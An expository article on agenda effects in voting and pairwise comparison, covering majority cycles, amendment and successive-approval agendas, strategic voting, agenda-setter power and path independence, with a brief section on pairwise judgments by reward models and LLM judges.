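# Agenda effects in pairwise comparison: how the order and structure of comparisons change what is chosen

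## What an agenda is and how it can change a choice

In the theory of voting and choice, an agenda is a plan for narrowing many options to one through a series of comparisons, usually between two options at a time. It sets which options are compared, in what order, and which drop out after each comparison. A parliament follows an agenda when it votes on amendments before the bill, and so does a company that finds the best of eight chatbot answers by comparing them in pairs. An agenda effect is a change in the result caused by changing the agenda while the options and the choosers' preferences stay the same.

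The smallest example needs three voters and three options, a, b and c. Voter 1 likes a best, then b, and c least. Voter 2 likes b best, then c, and a least. Voter 3 likes c best, then a, and b least.

Voters 1 and 3 rank a above b, so a beats b by two votes to one. By the same margin, b beats c with the support of voters 1 and 2, and c beats a with the support of voters 2 and 3. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. The cycle arises because a different pair of voters makes up each majority.

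Now let the group decide by sequential elimination. Two options meet, the loser drops out, and the winner faces the option that is left. There are three ways to do it:

| First vote | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|
| a against b (a wins) | a against c | c |
| b against c (b wins) | b against a | a |
| c against a (c wins) | c against b | b |

The option that sits out the first vote always wins. Whoever sets the order therefore picks the winner, even though every vote is an honest majority vote and nobody changes their mind. Whichever option wins, two of the three voters would have preferred the one eliminated in the first vote. When c wins, for example, two voters would rather have had b, which had already lost to a.

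The voters may never find this out. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, uses the same three rankings and points out how few of the majority preferences between pairs such a procedure reveals. With m options, sequential elimination takes m − 1 votes, but there are m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs. With ten options, voters compare only nine of the 45 pairs. The votes taken alone can never reveal a cycle, whatever the number of options.

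The table and all the examples below assume sincere voting, in which voters back the option they prefer at each vote. Strategic voters look ahead to what each vote leads to. In the first row, voter 1 can foresee that a would lose the final to c, whereas b would beat c. Since c is voter 1's last choice, voter 1 does better to vote for b instead of a, and b then wins. Osborne (2025), in *Sequential pairwise voting*, analyses agendas assuming that everyone votes strategically. The order still matters then, but coming last is no longer an advantage.

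### Who beats whom

We can record the wins in a win graph, which has a dot for each option and, for each pair, an arrow from the winner to the loser. (Graph theorists call it a tournament.) If there is an odd number of voters and none of them is indifferent between two options, every pair has exactly one arrow. The win graph is transitive if, whenever x beats y and y beats z, x also beats z. A transitive win graph is a ranking from best to worst, which a graph with a cycle can't be. Even voters with consistent rankings can produce a cycle. McGarvey proved in 1953, as Miller recounts, that every possible win graph is the majority result of some group of such voters.

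Suppose a fourth option, d, joins the three above, and every voter ranks it second. The rankings become a-d-b-c, b-d-c-a and c-d-a-b. Options a, b and c still form a cycle, but d beats each of them by two votes to one, even though it is nobody's favourite. An option that beats every other option head to head is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French philosopher who discovered majority cycles.

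If d moves down one place on every ballot, the ballots become a-b-d-c, b-c-d-a and c-a-d-b. Now d loses to each of the other three options, and there is no Condorcet winner. The top cycle, which some writers call the Smith set, is the smallest set of options whose members all beat every option outside it. Here it consists of a, b and c. If there is a Condorcet winner, the top cycle contains only that option. Otherwise it has at least three members, since in a set of two, one would beat the other and therefore every other option. The top cycle limits what an order of head-to-head votes can do, as the next section proves.

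### The main kinds of agenda

Sequential elimination is only one way of arranging the votes. The table shows the common agendas for four options.

| Agenda | How it runs with a, b, c and d | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential elimination | a–b → winner–c → winner–d | 3 |
| Successive approval | a: yes or no → b: yes or no → c: yes or no → otherwise d | 1 to 3 |
| Votes between sets | {a, b} or {c, d} → one of the two that remain | 2 |
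| Knockout bracket | a–b and c–d → winner–winner | 3 |
| Round robin | a–b, a–c, a–d, b–c, b–d, c–d | 6 |

Political scientists call sequential elimination the amendment agenda. In *Sequential pairwise voting*, Osborne explains how a list of four options can represent votes in a parliament. The last option is the status quo, the third is a bill, the second is an amendment to the bill, and the first is an amendment to the amendment. Members first settle the wording of the amendment, then decide whether to attach it, and finally vote on whether to pass the bill. The status quo therefore has the last place on the list, which was such an advantage in the three-voter example.

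Under successive approval, members vote yes or no on one option at a time. The first option to win a majority is chosen, and if all the others fail, the last one is chosen. According to Apesteguia et al. (2014), the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland use the amendment procedure, while the European Parliament and most of the rest of western and central Europe use successive approval.

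The meaning of a sincere vote is less obvious in a yes-or-no ballot of this kind, and Miller gives two readings. With the original three voters, the order is b, a, c, and c is the status quo. If voters say yes only to their favourite among the options still available, b is rejected with one vote, and c then beats a. If they say yes to anything they prefer to the status quo, b passes immediately with the votes of voters 1 and 2. The first reading favours later options and the second favours earlier ones, so anyone describing order effects under successive voting has to state which reading they assume.

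In general, each vote in an agenda is a choice between sets of outcomes. Robin Farquharson, who gave the first formal definition of parliamentary voting procedures in 1969, described a procedure as a tree in which the first vote divides the possible outcomes into two subsets, the next vote divides the surviving subset, and so on down to single outcomes. The subsets may overlap. If members propose two amendments to a bill and both could pass, the vote on the first amendment is a choice between two versions of the bill that contain it and two that do not. Rejection of the bill belongs to both subsets, because it remains possible whether or not the amendment passes. Successive approval also fits this description, since each vote is between one option and all those that remain.

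The other two agendas, the knockout bracket and the round robin, are familiar from sport. In a knockout bracket, options meet in rounds and each loser drops out. The seeding assigns options to places in the bracket. Four options allow only three different brackets, and the winner must beat two opponents. The last entrant in a sequential elimination needs to beat only one, so the same option can fare very differently under the two agendas, even though both take three comparisons. A round robin compares every pair without eliminating any option. The order of comparisons doesn't affect the tally, provided that each pair's result is the same whenever the comparison takes place. The winner is usually the option with the most pairwise wins, known as the Copeland winner. In the three-voter cycle, this rule produces a tie because each option has exactly one win. The number of comparisons also grows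 quickly, and 50 options require 1,225 in a round robin but only 49 in a bracket.

### Four ways an agenda can matter

No order or seeding of head-to-head votes can eliminate a Condorcet winner, an option that would beat each of the others, as long as people vote sincerely and each vote goes to the option that really has the majority. A Condorcet winner must enter the voting at some point, and it wins that vote and every later one.

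An agenda effect under sincere voting means that some part of this baseline has failed. There may be no Condorcet winner because of a cycle. The comparisons may contain random error. The agenda may group options into sets, so that the votes are not head to head. Or the judgment between two options may change with the context or with their position. These four causes are easy to confuse, and they need different remedies.

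A cycle among the leading options comes from the voters' preferences, so repeating the votes more carefully would not remove it. Three voters can rank three options in 216 ways, and Miller counts 12 of these, or 5.6 percent, that leave no Condorcet winner. With very many voters who rank the options at random, the share rises to about 8.8 percent for three options, roughly half for 11 and about 85 percent for 50. Random rankings are close to a worst case, but even a slight tendency for voters to see the options along a left-right line makes cycles much rarer. Miller notes that there are few clear real examples.

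Random error can produce an agenda effect where the underlying preferences have no cycle whatever. The standard way to describe such error is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option i a positive strength w_i and, as *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms on multiple data* (2022) sets it out, makes the chance of a win equal to the option's share of the two strengths:

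P(i beats j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

Let a have strength 4, b strength 2 and c strength 1. Then a beats b with probability 4/6, or 67 percent, b beats c with the same probability, and a beats c with probability 4/5. Only ratios matter, so strengths of 40, 20 and 10 would give the same chances. The favourites can never form a cycle in this model, because the stronger option is always more likely to win. But run a sequential elimination with a single comparison at each step, and the order makes a large difference:

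| Option that enters last | a wins | b wins | c wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 71% | 22% | 7% |
| b | 53% | 40% | 7% |
| c | 53% | 22% | 24% |

Every option does best when it enters last, because it then has to win only one comparison instead of two. Repeating each comparison reduces this advantage. If the best of three independent comparisons decides each pairing, a's chance of beating b rises from 67 to 74 percent, and with enough repetitions a wins almost certainly from any place in the order. Error can also produce a cycle of wins in a round robin when there is no cycle in the options' strengths. With one comparison per pair, this happens about 18 percent of the time for these three options.

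Grouping can defeat even a Condorcet winner, without any error. Option d from the earlier example beat every other option, and every voter ranked it second. If d comes first in a successive vote and the voters say yes only to their favourite, it loses by three votes to none.

That example has a cycle below d, but grouping can change the outcome without one. Suppose three voters are choosing between a left, a centre and a right proposal. The left voter ranks them left, centre, right; the centre voter ranks them centre, left, right; and the right voter ranks them right, centre, left. The win graph is transitive, since centre beats both rivals and left beats right. But if the first vote is between centre and the other two as a set, the left and right voters both choose the set because it contains their favourites. Centre is eliminated, and left then beats right. Levine and Plott (1975), in *On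 Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, had this sort of structure in mind when they called the "agenda or groupings" a major parameter in what a group will choose. More careful voting does not help here either; the agenda has to put single options against each other.

The last cause is a judge whose verdict depends on how the options are presented. So far we have assumed that each pair has a settled answer, or at least a settled probability. Suppose instead that a judge cannot separate three answers of nearly equal quality and always picks the one it reads first. If a sequential elimination shows the surviving answer first, the earliest entrant wins; if it shows the newcomer first, the last entrant wins. This position bias looks like reliability when the comparison is repeated in the same layout, because the verdict is the same each time, and it shows only when the two answers are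 swapped. Context can affect people in a similar way, for instance when an expensive flat seen in the morning makes the next one seem cheap. In such cases there may be no single win graph to which an agenda can be applied.

### Pairs in the training and judging of AI

Reward models and LLM judges now produce very large numbers of pairwise judgments of AI outputs. To train a reward model, developers have people or other AI models mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. The reward model learns to give every answer a single score that fits those choices, and developers use the scores to train another model or to select among its outputs. An LLM judge is a large language model whose prompt contains two answers and an instruction to say which is better, without a separate scoring model.

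Developers work with pairs mostly for practical reasons. It is hard to say whether an essay deserves a six or a seven, and two raters may mean different things by a seven, but either of them can usually say which of two essays is better. Pairwise labels also cost less to collect, because making a handful of these choices takes far less time than ranking twenty answers in full. Developers commonly turn the labels into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, treating each score as the logarithm of an answer's strength. A lead of one point then means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73 percent chance that the higher-scoring answer wins.

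## Proofs about which options an order of votes can make win

Under sincere sequential elimination, an option wins under some order of votes if and only if it belongs to the top cycle. This gives whoever sets the order more power than the three-option example suggested. In that example the winner was always some voter's first choice, but with four options the winner can be an option that every voter ranks below the same losing option.

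Miller shows this with three voters, who rank the options x, y, z and w as follows:

- Voter 1: x, y, z, w
- Voter 2: y, z, w, x
- Voter 3: z, w, x, y

By two votes to one, x beats y, y beats z and w, and z and w each beat x. All three voters prefer z to w. Since x beats y, y beats z, z beats w and w beats x, the four options form a loop, so the top cycle contains all of them.

Suppose that the first vote is between y and z, and that the winner meets x and then w. Voters 1 and 2 choose y over z, voters 1 and 3 choose x over y, and voters 2 and 3 choose w over x. So w wins, although every voter would rather have z, which went out in the first vote. Other orders elect each of the other three options:

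| Order | First vote | Second vote | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| y, z, x, w | y beats z | x beats y | w beats x |
| z, w, y, x | z beats w | y beats z | x beats y |
| x, w, z, y | w beats x | z beats w | y beats z |
| x, y, w, z | x beats y | w beats x | z beats w |

### The proof for sincere voters

One half of the proof shows that the final winner always belongs to the top cycle. A member of the top cycle eventually enters the voting and beats any option outside it that it meets. Only another member can defeat it, and the same is true of each member that replaces it.

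For the other half, we have to find, for each member a of the top cycle, an order that elects a. We first show that chains of wins lead from a to every other option. Suppose they did not, and let R be the set of options that they do reach, including a itself. Any option outside R must beat every member of R, because if it lost to one of them, a chain would reach it. The top cycle is the smallest set whose members all beat everything outside the set, and it lies inside every other such set. (If two such sets each had a member that the other lacked, those two options would have to beat each other.) The options outside R form such a set, so the top cycle would lie entirely outside R, which is impossible because a belongs to both.

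We can sort the options by the number of wins it takes to reach them from a. The options that a beats are at distance one, those that they beat (and a doesn't) are at distance two, and so on. The list starts with the most distant options and ends with a. Suppose the greatest distance is three. Once all the options at that distance have entered, the survivor is one of them. Some option at distance two beats it, and all the options at distance two enter next, so one of them must replace it. The same thing happens at each smaller distance until an option at distance one faces a and loses. For w, the nearest option is x, then y, then z, so the list is z, y, x, w. This is the order that elected w above, since swapping the first two options makes no difference.

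The theorem guarantees only that a suitable order exists, and there may be very few. The four options can be ordered in 12 ways, if we count lists that differ only in their first two places as one. Option y wins under five of these orders, x under three, z under three, and w under only one. A late place helps an option, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for winning. With the order x, w, y, z, for example, y wins even though z comes last. An option in one of the first two places has to beat all the others, so it can win only if it is a Condorcet winner. Options outside the top cycle don't affect the result, wherever they are placed.

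Procedure may also rule out the order that a chair would need. Miller points out that parliamentary amendment voting puts the status quo last. In the example, if x or y is the status quo, it wins whatever the order of the other three. The chair's choice of order can change the result only if the status quo is z or w. The chair also could not get w from a knockout bracket, because the winner must beat two opponents and w beats only x.

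### Voters who look ahead

Sincere voters in the example end up with w because they treat each vote as if it were the last. Farquharson asked what voters would do if they foresaw the consequences of each vote. His book drew on a letter about the order of voting that Pliny the Younger wrote in AD 105.

The usual equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing their own vote alone, is too weak to determine which option wins. If all three voters vote for w, no single voter can change the result, so this is an equilibrium whatever their preferences. Farquharson solved this by discarding dominated strategies, meaning plans that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. In a final vote between two options, it never helps to vote for the one you like less, so we can discard every plan that does so. That settles the result of every possible final vote. The vote before it is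 then a choice between two known results, so we can discard dominated plans there too, and so on back to the first vote. *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation* (Barberà and Gerber, 2017) sets out this argument for any agenda made of two-way votes and for any size of majority.

In practice, one works backwards from the last vote, a method that McKelvey and Niemi formalised for voting in 1978. In the order that elected w, y faces z, the winner faces x, and the winner of that vote faces w. In the final vote, y or z would beat w, but x would lose to it. If x wins the second vote, w therefore wins overall. If y has survived the first vote, the second vote is effectively between y and w. Voter 1 likes x best but votes for y, because x would lose to w, voter 1's last choice. Voter 2 also votes for y, so y goes through. If z has survived instead, the second vote is effectively between z and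 w, and everyone votes for z. Whichever option wins the first vote therefore wins overall. Voters 1 and 2 choose y, so y is the final winner.

This assumes that the voters know the relevant parts of the win graph. It also becomes laborious on long lists, since the number of possible situations grows with every vote. Shepsle and Weingast published a shortcut in 1984, which *A Foundation for Strategic Agenda Voting* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Masatlioglu, 2012) restates and proves. We keep the last option on the list, then go backwards, keeping each option that beats all those kept so far. Strategic voters elect the last option kept. For the list z, y, x, w, we keep w, pass over x because it loses to w, keep y because it beats w, and pass over z because it loses to y. The winner is y, as before.

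To see why the shortcut works, suppose it is right for lists one option shorter. Let a and b be the first two options, let K be the options we keep from the rest of the list, and let c be the last one we keep. If a survives the first vote, the outcome is a if a beats everything in K, and c otherwise. The same is true of b. If neither beats everything in K, the outcome is c whichever survives. If only one does, the first vote is in effect between that option and c, and that option wins because it beats everything in K, including c. If both do, the first vote decides between a and b. The shortcut picks the same winner in every case.

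### The Banks set and the uncovered set

We can also use the shortcut to find which options can win under some amendment agenda when voters are strategic. The options we keep form a chain, in which each one beats all those kept before it. No option on the list beats every member of the chain, because we would have kept any option that did. Conversely, if we start with any chain that no option beats in full and put its members at the end of the list, with the weakest last, the shortcut keeps exactly those members and elects the strongest. So an option can win if and only if it is the strongest member of such a chain. Jeffrey Banks proved this in 1985, and the set of these options is now called the Banks set.

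A simpler test rules out many options without a search for chains. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. In the example, z covers w because z beats both w and x, the only option that w beats. In any chain with w at the top, w beats all the other options, so z beats the whole chain. So w is not in the Banks set, and strategic voters never elect it in an amendment agenda. The same argument excludes every covered option. Miller proved in 1980 that strategic voters in an amendment agenda always choose from the uncovered set, which consists of the options that no other option covers. The Banks set lies inside the uncovered set and can be smaller. In the example, both sets consist of x, y and z.

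Option w fails the test because all voters prefer another option to it. Whenever all voters prefer one option to another, the first covers the second, since any majority that ranks the second above a third option also ranks the first above that third option. Strategic voting in an amendment agenda therefore prevents the worst result of sincere voting, which is choosing an option that everyone likes less than an available alternative.

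It does not remove the influence of the order. For the four options, the results depend on which one comes last:

| Last option | Possible winners, sincere voters | Winner, strategic voters |
|---|---|---|
| x | x | z |
| y | y | x |
| z | y, z | y |
| w | w, y, z | y |

When voters are strategic, the last place on the list becomes a handicap. The last option must win the final vote to be chosen, and unless it is a Condorcet winner, some other option beats it. Voters who look ahead can arrange for the two to meet in that vote. Miller adds that whenever sincere and strategic voting lead to different winners in an amendment agenda, the strategic winner comes earlier on the list and beats the sincere winner head to head. Because the status quo comes last, it is easier to change when voters are strategic.

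Successive approval gives different results. Under the order w, x, y, z, voters who get as far as y will choose it over z. They would therefore accept x one step earlier, because x beats y. Rejecting w in the first vote thus means getting x, and voters 2 and 3 prefer w to x. So strategic voters adopt w immediately, even though all of them would rather have z. Miller showed in 1977 that strategic voting under successive approval always produces the same outcome as sincere sequential elimination with the list reversed. The theorem for sincere voters therefore also applies here, and every option in the top cycle wins under some order.

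If there is a Condorcet winner, strategic voters elect it under any agenda made up of two-way votes, including agendas that group options into sets. In the earlier example of left, centre and right proposals, a first vote between centre and the other two as a set eliminated centre. Strategic voters know that the set would lead to left, so they treat the first vote as centre against left, and centre wins. This result requires voters to predict which option each set would lead to.

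### McKelvey's theorem on policy spaces

If the top cycle contains four options, a chair can make at most four options win. In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved that when policies can vary continuously, the top cycle may contain every possible policy.

The theorem treats policies as points in a space with at least two dimensions, such as spending on roads and spending on schools. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it. Everyone votes sincerely, and a simple majority decides. If every policy loses to some other policy, then a finite series of votes leads from any policy to any other, with each new policy beating the one before it. In one dimension the median voter's ideal point is a Condorcet winner, so this condition fails. In two or more dimensions an unbeaten policy requires an unusual symmetry, for instance one voter's ideal point in the centre and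 the others' in pairs on exactly opposite sides of it.

An example with three voters shows how the series works. Each policy is a pair of numbers, the changes in the roads and schools budgets, in millions. Voter A's ideal point is (0, 0), B's is (2, 0) and C's is (0, 2). The current policy, (0.5, 0.5), lies inside the triangle formed by these points.

| Vote | New policy | Voters who prefer it to the previous one |
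|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.4, 1.4) | B and C |
| 2 | (1.4, −1.3) | A and B |
| 3 | (−1.3, −1.3) | A and C |
| 4 | (3.2, 3.2) | B and C |

After four votes, all three voters like the policy less than the original. At each step, the setter reflects the current policy across the line through two voters' ideal points. The mirror image is as far from both ideal points as the current policy is, so the setter proposes a point slightly nearer the line, which both voters prefer to the current policy. By repeating these steps, the setter can move the policy as far away as they like. Once it is far enough away, all three voters prefer the setter's real target, wherever it is, and the setter proposes it last.

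The theorem proves only that a path exists, though it has often been read as a prediction of chaos. It doesn't show which policy a legislature will adopt, or that policy will keep changing when nobody controls the agenda. To exploit the path, a setter needs detailed knowledge of the voters' preferences, a monopoly on proposals and enough time for all the votes. The voters must also keep approving small improvements without noticing where they lead.

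Shepsle and Weingast showed that a setter who announces a fixed list of proposals to strategic voters can reach only policies that the starting policy does not cover, as Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) recount in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*. McKelvey found in 1986 that this limit keeps the outcome fairly near the starting policy, and that the possible distance between the two shrinks to zero as the voters' ideal points converge.

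### When the agenda is not fixed in advance

These results describe how people vote when the list is given. But committee members who can foresee the votes can also use that foresight when they decide what to propose. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2004), in *Equilibrium Agenda Formation*, analysed agendas that the participants build themselves, adding proposals until nobody wants to add another. Under the amendment procedure, the possible outcomes are again those in the Banks set. Competition over the agenda would therefore exclude w in the example but leave x, y and z all possible. Miller also cites a 1987 result by David Austen-Smith that sincere and strategic voting can coincide when people choose their proposals strategically. If so, apparently sincere votes do not show that the voters failed to look ahead, since the proposers may have anticipated strategic voting when they chose what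 to propose.

Another reply is that voters may not know the whole win graph. In *The Welfare Consequences of Strategic Voting in Two Commonly Used Parliamentary Agendas*, Aki Lehtinen (2007) simulated voters who knew one another's preferences only imperfectly and voted to maximise their expected utility. Under a wide range of assumptions, average utility was higher than with sincere voting. This is plausibly because people are more willing to give up a vote for their preferred option when they prefer it only slightly, so strategic voting lets the strength of preferences count. The finding concerns averages and depends on adding up utilities across people, which majority voting does not do. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the view that strategic voting only makes agendas more arbitrary.

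Ali and colleagues reach a less reassuring conclusion, using a model in which the setter proposes policies one at a time instead of announcing a list. Voting starts with a default policy and lasts a known number of rounds. In each round, the setter can propose any policy, and the voters decide whether it replaces the default. The default after the last round takes effect. The setter can react to earlier votes but can't make binding promises about later proposals, and the voters, who are fully strategic, know this.

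Their opening example uses the same three rankings as the one above. The default is z, and the setter ranks the options w, x, y, z. With three rounds left, the setter can obtain w, which every voter likes less than z.

We can check this by working backward from the last round. There, the setter will propose the option they rank highest among those that can beat the default. That option is y if the default is z, x if the default is y, and w if the default is x. In the second round, if the default is z, the setter proposes y. Accepting y leads to x in the last round, while rejecting it leads to y. A majority prefers x to y, so the proposal passes and the outcome is x. If the default in the second round is y, the setter proposes x. Accepting x leads to w, while rejecting it leads to x. A majority prefers w to x, so this proposal also passes and the outcome is w. In the first round, the setter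 proposes y in place of z. The voters know that accepting y will lead to w and rejecting it will lead to x, so voters 2 and 3 accept.

The proposals are y, x and w, in that order, as they would be with sincere voters. Sincere voters would form a new majority at each step, but here voters 2 and 3 support every proposal, because each vote is in effect a choice between w and x. Both would like to keep z, but rejecting the first two proposals would not achieve this, since voters 1 and 2 would then accept y in the last round.

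The setter's success depends on the number of rounds and on what the setter is able to do:

| Starting from z, with a setter who ranks w, x, y, z | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Fixed list, sincere voters | w |
| Fixed list, strategic voters | x |
| Proposals in real time, one round | y |
| Proposals in real time, two rounds | x |
| Proposals in real time, three or more rounds | w |
| Proposals in real time, no last round | y |

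When there is no last round, being free to make further proposals weakens the setter. Voters will not replace y with x, because they know the setter would then move on to w, and a majority prefers y to w. Ali and colleagues take this case from earlier work on open-ended bargaining and prove that a setter never does worse with a fixed deadline than without one. A setter may therefore have good reason to create a deadline, for example by tying a proposal to the date when the government will run out of money.

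A choice is manipulable if, for every option except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority of voters prefer. Their main theorem shows that, with a finite number of options and no ties in anyone's preferences, the setter regains full power, obtaining the favourite from every starting point, if and only if the choice is manipulable and there are enough rounds (one fewer than the number of options always suffices). Whether a choice is manipulable depends partly on the setter's own preferences. Suppose the setter in the example ranked the options w, y, x, z instead. From z the setter could still reach y, but the only option that beats y is x, which this setter likes less, so the setter would be stuck at y however many rounds there were.

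Manipulable choices are common when policies have many aspects. If voters and the setter judge policies by distance from their ideal points, almost every arrangement of those points is manipulable in three or more dimensions. In two dimensions, which were enough for McKelvey's theorem, the condition fails whenever the setter's ideal point lies outside the area that the voters' ideal points enclose. Dividing a sum of money is always manipulable under majority rule, because taking a share from one voter can make everybody else better off. Three rounds are then enough, even if proposals need a two-thirds majority. A setter who faces resistance on a single issue can therefore gain by bundling it with other issues or with local spending.

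In the model, only the setter can make proposals, and everyone knows everyone else's preferences. Ali and colleagues leave open how far voters could protect themselves by forming blocs that the setter cannot play off against each other. Voters 2 and 3 would have a strong motive to form one, since an enforceable agreement to reject every proposal would keep z, which both prefer to w.

### Other agendas and other majorities

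Many legislatures use agendas that are neither pure sequential elimination nor pure successive approval. When members of the US Congress propose two incompatible amendments, for example, they vote on the first, take up the second only if the first fails, and then vote between the resulting bill and the status quo. *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (Horan 2021) analyses a broad class of "simple agendas", which includes this mixture and both standard types. In a simple agenda, the next question depends only on which options remain. Once a vote puts some options at risk, voters settle the contest among those options before turning to the others.

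Horan proves that two conditions identify the results that strategic voters can produce with such agendas. First, removing an option that loses to all the others never changes the winner. Second, any set of options can be split into two smaller sets, possibly overlapping, so that the overall winner is the majority's choice between the winners of the two. This second condition is weaker than path independence, which would require the same result for every way of splitting the set. In a simple agenda, the only split that is sure to meet it for all possible preferences is the one the agenda makes in the first vote.

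The standard types of agenda differ in how many options they put at a disadvantage. In an amendment agenda with three or more options, strategic voters elect the last option only if it is a Condorcet winner. Under successive approval, the same is true of each of the last two options. Strategic voting under successive approval gives the same result as sincere sequential elimination in the reverse order, where either of the first two options wins only if it is a Condorcet winner.

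Apesteguia and colleagues compare successive approval and the amendment procedure on cycles of three options, such as the original cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. With strategic voters, successive approval always elects the option that comes first, whichever way the cycle runs, and an amendment agenda never elects the option that comes last. It elects the option that beats the last one, so b wins if c is last. They show that these properties, together with one condition on Condorcet winners or losers and one on consistency between larger and smaller sets of options, are enough to identify each procedure completely.

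Simple agendas also have the property that the winner still wins if it moves up in some voter's ranking and nothing else changes. Horan shows by example that other agendas can lack this property. The options are a, b, c, d and e, and the first vote is between the sets {a, e} and {b, c, d, e}. If the first set wins, the voters choose between a and e; if the second wins, they use successive approval in the order b, c, d, e. Suppose that e beats a and c, that b and d beat e, and that c beats b and d. Strategic voters expect e from the first set and c from the second, so they choose e. Now suppose e gains support and beats d as well. The second set then leads to b instead of c, because e would beat d and c but lose to b. The first vote becomes a choice between e and b, and b wins, so e loses after gaining support. This happens because e is on both sides of the first vote, so a change in its support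 also changes what it has to beat.

All of these results assume simple majorities. Barberà and Gerber extend the comparison between the two standard procedures to any quota, the number of votes a proposal needs to pass. Under every quota, a setter who can obtain an outcome from strategic voters with some amendment agenda can also obtain it with some successive agenda, but the reverse is often false. In the four-option example, a setter can obtain any option with successive approval, but can't obtain w with an amendment agenda.

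Simple majority voting makes the order irrelevant for more combinations of preferences than any other quota does. But when the order does matter under simple majority, no single quota always leaves the setter with the fewest possible outcomes. In the example, a higher quota leaves the setter with fewer, because w can no longer win if successive approval requires all three votes. If w comes before the last option, voter 1 rejects it because it is their last choice. If w comes last, all three voters accept z before reaching it. The setter can still obtain x, y or z by putting the desired option last, because any voter can block an earlier option and no option is unanimously preferred to any of these three.

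## Proofs about when the order cannot matter

Nobody can manipulate a choice by rearranging it if every arrangement gives the same result. Plott (1973) called this property path independence and defined it for any rule of choice, whether a committee or one person applies it. Let C(S) stand for what the rule picks from a set of options S. It may contain several options if they tie. The rule is path independent if, for any two sets A and B,

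C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B))

The left side is the choice from all the options in A and B at once. The right side is the result of choosing from A and from B separately, then choosing again among the winners.

Path independence requires every order of comparison to give the same result as choosing from all the options at once. Anyone who picks the top options in a ranking meets this condition, but a cycle makes it impossible. In the original three-voter cycle, the option left out of the first vote always won, so each order gave a different result, and these results can't all match the choice from all three options at once.

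Kenneth Arrow used this connection to defend his view that a group's preferences should be transitive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, James Buchanan had objected in 1954 that Arrow was transferring a property of individual choice to groups. Arrow replied in a later edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values* that transitivity keeps a group's choices from depending on the path it takes to reach them. Plott then worked out what this independence from the path requires.

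Path independence is closely related to an older condition called choice consistency, or property α, which Herman Chernoff proposed in 1954 and Amartya Sen analysed in 1971. Under this condition, if a rule picks an option from a set, it must also pick that option from any subset that contains it. For example, if the fastest runner in the world is Kenyan, that runner must also be the fastest in Kenya. For rules that always pick exactly one option, the two conditions are equivalent, and a rule meets them only if it always picks the top option in some strict ranking.

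When ties are possible, path independence also requires the choice to stay the same when we remove options that the rule did not pick. This requirement and choice consistency are together enough for path independence. By choice consistency, everything the rule picks from A ∪ B is also among its picks from A or from B. The final round therefore leaves out only options that the rule would not have picked from A ∪ B, and removing them does not change the choice.

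Suppose an employer shortlists both a and b when they are the only candidates, only b from b and c, only a from a and c, and only a from all three. These choices satisfy choice consistency but not path independence. If the employer looks at b and c first, b goes through and is then shortlisted with a, but a shortlist drawn from all three at once contains only a. If the employer then picks at random from the shortlist, a may lose to b when only those two apply, but is certain to get the job when c applies too. Caliari and Petri (2025), in *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload*, study choosers who shortlist every option that is good enough and then pick from the shortlist with chances proportional to the options' strengths. They prove that the shortlisting is path independent if and only if the options can be given strengths, consistent with the shortlisting, under which adding an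 option never raises another's chance of being chosen.

### Three conditions with one name

Several conditions are called "independence of irrelevant alternatives" (IIA). They all require that a third option not affect the verdict between two others, but they concern different kinds of change.

| Version | What changes | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow's | How voters rank other options | The group's verdict between a and b |
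| Luce's | Which other options are available | The odds of choosing a rather than b |
| Choice consistency | Some options that the chooser did not need are removed | An option picked before is still picked |

The Borda count violates Arrow's version. Each voter gives an option one point for every rival they rank below it. Suppose three voters rank the options a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. Then b wins with seven points to a's six. If the two voters move c to the bottom, so that their ranking is b, a, c, then a wins by eight points to seven, even though no voter has changed how they rank a against b.

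R. Duncan Luce's version, the choice axiom of 1959, applies to choices that are partly random. It requires the probability of choosing a from a large set to equal the probability that the choice falls in a smaller set containing a, multiplied by the probability of choosing a when only that smaller set is available. According to *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020), the axiom is equivalent to the odds between two options being the same in every set that contains both. If neither option in a pair is ever certain to win, the axiom holds exactly when each option can be given a strength such that its probability of being chosen is its share of the total strength available. With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If a, b and c have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the odds of a against b are two to one whether or not c is available.

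The standard counterexample is a commuter who is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. If an identical blue bus begins to run, the two buses will probably split the bus trips, so the commuter still drives half the time and takes each bus a quarter of the time. The odds of driving rather than taking the red bus have then risen from 1:1 to 2:1.

It can even be sensible to violate choice consistency. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, discuss an example by Colin Blyth about betting on runners. The following times reproduce the probabilities in it:

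| Runner | Time in minutes |
|---|---|
| a | Always 4 |
| b | 1 (22% of the time), 3 (22%) or 5 (56%) |
| c | 2 (49%) or 6 (51%) |

In two-runner races, a beats b 56 percent of the time and c 51 percent of the time, and b beats c 62 percent of the time. But when all three run together, a wins only 29 percent of the races, b wins 33 percent and c wins 38 percent. A gambler who always backs the most likely winner will choose a over c when only those two race, but will choose c when b joins them. The pairwise results contain no cycle, yet they rank the runners in the opposite order from the three-way race. Splitting a race into heats can therefore favour a different runner even if nobody manipulates the heats.

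### Majority rule, the Borda count and Arrow's theorem

Majority voting on pairs satisfies Arrow's IIA, because whether a beats b depends only on how each voter ranks those two. When there is a cycle, the final choice still depends on the order, because the agenda determines which pairs the group votes on and Arrow's condition applies only to the result for each pair. In the original three-voter example, voters' opinions of b have no effect on whether c beats a. But if b faces c first, b eliminates c, and a then beats b and wins.

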